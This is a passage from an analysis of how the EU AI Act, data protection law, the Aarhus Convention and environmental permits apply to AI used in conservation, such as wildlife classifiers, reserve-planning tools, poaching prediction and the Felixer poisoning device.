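Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These requirements correspond to causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. They do less to ensure self-control and motivation, because an agency can still give one tired ranger 300 alerts a night, however well the provider designs the system.

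Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for the police. A wildlife agency could adopt the same rule voluntarily for alerts that lead to a shooting.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", a tendency that Article 14 calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the provider must make this awareness possible, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff and has organisational and motivational causes as well as technical ones. Deployers must assign oversight to people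 with the necessary skills, but those people may still lack time. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias rather than regulate the bias itself.

Enforcement is also difficult because, for many decisions, nobody knows the right answer. It is hard to prove that a recruiter deferred too much to a machine if nobody can establish who the best candidate was. By contrast, Bondi and colleagues knew which Serengeti images contained an animal, so they could count how often people followed a wrong prediction. The Act covers hiring but mostly leaves out species identification, where the rule on automation bias would be easier to enforce.

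None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that qualify through a product. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a ministry bought a high-risk system in November 2027, it could use the system for more than two and a half years before Articles 13 and 14 applied.

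### Four systems tested against the list

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bird-sound classifier | No | Identifying animals is not an Annex III use, and the software has no safety function |
| Reserve-planning tool | No | It ranks places, and none of the eight areas covers conservation or land use |
| Poaching-prediction tool that profiles people | Yes, if law enforcement uses it | Annex III covers profiling in the detection and investigation of crime |
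| Automatic poisoning device | Uncertain | It might qualify as machinery, but Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to it directly |

A bird classifier may fall outside the Act if its developers built it solely for scientific research. The Act also exempts most free, open-source systems that are not high-risk. Organisations that use other classifiers have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the 2026 amendments they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

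A planning tool like CAPTAIN can affect a landowner's income or a village's access to its forest, but it assesses land rather than people. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, lawmakers accept that biased tools for scoring permit applications can restrict people's rights. They mention this only to justify letting developers use sensitive personal data to correct the bias, and they did not add such tools to the high-risk list.

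How the Act treats the poaching tool depends largely on who uses it. A park service with the power to investigate crimes would count as law enforcement, while a charity that plans its own patrols might not. The Act also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A tool that predicts only where snares will appear, without assessing anyone, probably isn't high-risk. This distinction may make little difference to a woman who collects firewood in that part of the forest, because patrols will come whether or not the tool assesses individuals.

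The poisoning device is the hardest to classify. A safety component must protect the health and safety of "persons or property", or endanger them if it fails. If a machine like the Australian Felixer were sold in the EU, its camera could count as a safety component because it might fail to recognise a farmer's dog, which is property. Failing to recognise a European wildcat, which looks very much like a domestic cat, would be irrelevant if nobody owned the animal, as is often the case. Similarly, a camera that stops a turbine for an eagle doesn't become a safety component by protecting the eagle.

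Even if the device qualified, the European Union has moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. By August 2028, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the law on machinery. That law also covers domestic animals where appropriate, so the dog might again be better protected than the wildcat.

### What the Act's references to the environment add

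Article 1 of the Act includes environmental protection in the Act's purpose, but Article 9 only requires providers of high-risk systems to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The argument that environmental protection is one of those rights is fairly weak. Article 1 mentions it alongside the rights in the EU's Charter, but the Charter's provision on the environment sets a goal for EU policy and doesn't give anyone an individual right.

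Providers must report any "serious incident", which is defined to include serious harm to the environment. This duty also applies only to high-risk systems. If the poaching tool led to the destruction of a wetland, its provider would have to report it, but the provider of a reserve-planning tool that did the same would not.

Environmental crime also appears in Annex II, a list of offences for which police may use live facial recognition in public places to find a suspect. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use. Including environmental crime in the list may help police catch poachers, but through more surveillance of people.

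The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only because of risks to people. It couldn't add reserve planning on the grounds that mistakes might cause extinctions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to change the Act to allow that.

Article 50, which is separate from the high-risk rules, could help people who check wildlife records. It requires providers of image generators to mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Systems on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. A mark might have alerted iNaturalist's reviewers to the photograph of a Brazilian oriole that an AI tool turned into a North American blackbird, if the mark had survived the upload. Standard editing tools are exempt, and a provider might argue that a request to make a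 photograph "look better" is standard editing.

### When a wildlife camera records a person

The AI Act leaves data protection law in place. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a close British counterpart, covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. A photograph of a hiker's face is personal data, and so is a blurred picture of a woman if her neighbours can still recognise her. A recording of a bat is not personal data unless it also contains a recognisable human voice.

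An organisation that collects such data needs a legal basis, which doesn't have to be consent. A public agency can rely on its official tasks, and a charity can often rely on a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. Either must tell people about the recording, collect no more data than it needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. People can ask for a copy and can object, though the organisation may continue if it has compelling reasons. In the earlier example of cameras around a village, these rules would give the villagers stronger rights than consultation alone, but not the power to refuse.

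The GDPR also limits new uses of data that has already been collected. For example, a deer project that wanted to pass pictures of apparently illegal activity to the police would need a legal ground. The limits are looser for research. A householder whose camera covers only a private garden is exempt.

The law protects individuals rather than groups. If elders tell a researcher where turtles nest, the map may contain no personal data, even though the knowledge belongs to the community. This is one reason communities need contracts or principles such as CARE.

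### Asking for the model behind a decision

The Aarhus Convention protects people too, but it gives them rights over decisions about nature. It entered into force in October 2001 (UNECE, *The Aarhus Convention*, 2014), and most of its parties are in Europe and Central Asia. People have the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and have access to justice (Martins, *Aarhus Convention*, 2026). The European Commission explains that access to justice means review by a court or another independent body.

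If an agency in a member country used a scoring tool to choose between two reserves, a resident could ask for the species records, the maps and the weight $k$ given to threatened species without giving a reason. The agency would normally have a month to answer. The convention's definition of environmental information covers data on biological diversity, as well as the economic analyses and assumptions that officials use in environmental decisions, which arguably include the weight.

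It is less clear whether the resident could get the model itself. The agency might refuse because the software is a trade secret, or because it never received a copy from the company that runs it. The agency could avoid not having a copy by requiring one in its contract. The convention also lets authorities withhold information that could harm the environment if released, such as the breeding sites of rare species, so they could release the weights and keep the orchids' coordinates secret.

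No published decision appears to have applied the convention to a machine learning model yet. *Dawn of a new information frontier* (Whittaker and Weaver, 2025) examines what AI means for the convention's right of access. The closest precedent may be a 2017 ruling by the Netherlands' highest administrative court on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen farms and other projects deposit on protected nature areas. The court held that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software, because people couldn't otherwise challenge permits that relied on it on equal terms. AERIUS uses formulas that people wrote, so the ruling doesn't settle what a government must publish about a neural network.

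The convention can also help people object on nature's behalf, because it recognises that environmental organisations have an interest in certain decisions even if their members don't live nearby. But objectors need functioning institutions, and Martins, writing for a network of environmental groups, accuses governments of letting the convention weaken by withholding money. The convention also doesn't help a dog owner near a Felixer, because Australia hasn't joined.

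### Recommendations and resolutions

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, covers more of the subject than the binding laws do. One of its core values is that the environment and ecosystems should flourish throughout an AI system's life. Under it, governments should tell people when an AI system has informed a decision that affects their rights, and should involve local and Indigenous communities in systems that monitor ecosystems. Its definition of human oversight includes public oversight as well as supervision by individuals.

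The Recommendation calls for "final human determination" where a decision is irreversible or concerns life and death. This passage was probably written with human lives in mind, but poisoning a cat is irreversible too. Read literally, it would require a person to approve every shot from a device like the Felixer. But governments apply the Recommendation voluntarily, so nobody could go to court to enforce this.

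The Convention on Biological Diversity binds its parties but has done little about AI so far. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*, a news report on the treaty's 17th conference, mentions decisions on protected areas, invasive species, synthetic biology and several other subjects, but none on AI, though a news report could miss a clause on AI inside another decision. The conference also set the working rules for a permanent body on Indigenous and local knowledge, which could be a natural place to discuss the use of that knowledge in training data. The targets that countries adopted in 2022 already call for free, prior and informed consent before anyone accesses traditional knowledge.

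Members of IUCN, a union of governments, public agencies and conservation organisations, adopted a resolution on AI at their congress in Abu Dhabi (IUCN, 2025). Their concerns included opacity, biased algorithms and threats to data sovereignty, and they asked for a working group to draft a policy and guidelines on AI in conservation. The resolution itself sets no standard for transparency or oversight. Its proponents warned that others might otherwise write the global rules without enough thought for ecology.

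According to the University of Cambridge, IUCN's existing guidelines on subjects such as moving endangered species are widely respected. New guidelines on AI could therefore influence projects without being law, especially if funders made them a condition of grants. They would need to be specific, because a project can claim to have "appropriate oversight" much more easily than it can claim to have reported recall for every threatened species at the site.

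### What a permit can do

Many environmental laws regulate an action whether a person or a machine performs it. The EU's Habitats Directive, for example, bans the deliberate killing of strictly protected animals, including bats, unless an authority grants an exemption. Because the authority can refuse an exemption, it can also attach conditions to one, which gives it a way to regulate the machine.

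The permit for one early Felixer trial required two weeks in photo-only mode before anyone loaded poison. Unlike the AI Act, this condition produced evidence about the animals at that site before any of them could be harmed, and it didn't depend on whether their interests counted as human rights or property.

Two weeks may be too short, though. Suppose a rare marsupial passes the device three times a night. That gives 42 passes, and even if the device makes no mistakes, its true error rate $p$ for that species could still be about 7%. The number of clean passes, $n$, needed to rule out a higher error rate with 95% confidence is:

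$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For an error rate of 1%, $n$ is about 300, which would take 100 nights. A permit should therefore specify a number of passes by each vulnerable species rather than a number of weeks, as the Western Australian team did with its 100 numbat detections. It could also require a new test after a software upgrade, and automatic suspension of the device after it poisons one numbat.

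Nobody needs a permit to run a species distribution model on a laptop, and an official who knows marsupials well may not know what to ask about a classifier. But officials can often influence such models indirectly. For example, a planning authority could reject a bat survey for a new road unless the developer reports how often the software misses each protected species.

### Should environmental systems count as high-risk?

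The case for extending the strict rules goes roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers should impose strict duties on AI systems that can cause serious, irreversible harm.
2. Some environmental systems can cause such harm, for example by poisoning a protected animal or directing a road through its last habitat.
3. Existing environmental law doesn't ensure that these systems are transparent and well overseen.
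4. So lawmakers should treat these systems as high-risk.

The AI Act already counts serious environmental harm as a serious incident once it has happened. It is hard to see why a provider that must report such harm should not also have to consider it beforehand. This is a reason against limiting the first premise to harm to humans and leaving nature to environmental law, as some people would.

The second premise is true of only some systems. If "environmental AI" became a high-risk category, it would include apps that identify garden birds. A small charity would have to pay for risk management, documentation and conformity assessment to publish a map of robins. Open-source developers would lose their exemption, and some might stop releasing their models. Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems by listing particular uses, such as killing or poisoning animals without a person's approval,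 or helping public authorities decide whether a project may destroy habitat.

The Felixer's permits count against the third premise, since they set stricter conditions on testing than Articles 13 and 14 would. This objection is weaker for planning tools. People may be able to use information laws to find out how a tool ranked two valleys, but those laws don't require anyone to test the tool before using it.

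Even if all three premises are true, the AI Act may be the wrong place for the new duties. Its oversight rules assume that someone can intervene while a system is in use, but intervening can't help an animal that a device has already sprayed. A certificate of conformity could also give a town the false reassurance that Ben Green fears, because inspectors would have checked the device for risks to people without testing it on wildcats. Adding test requirements to nature and planning law would leave the decision to officials who know the species. But each country or region would have to write its own requirements, and those with the fewest ecologists might well write none.
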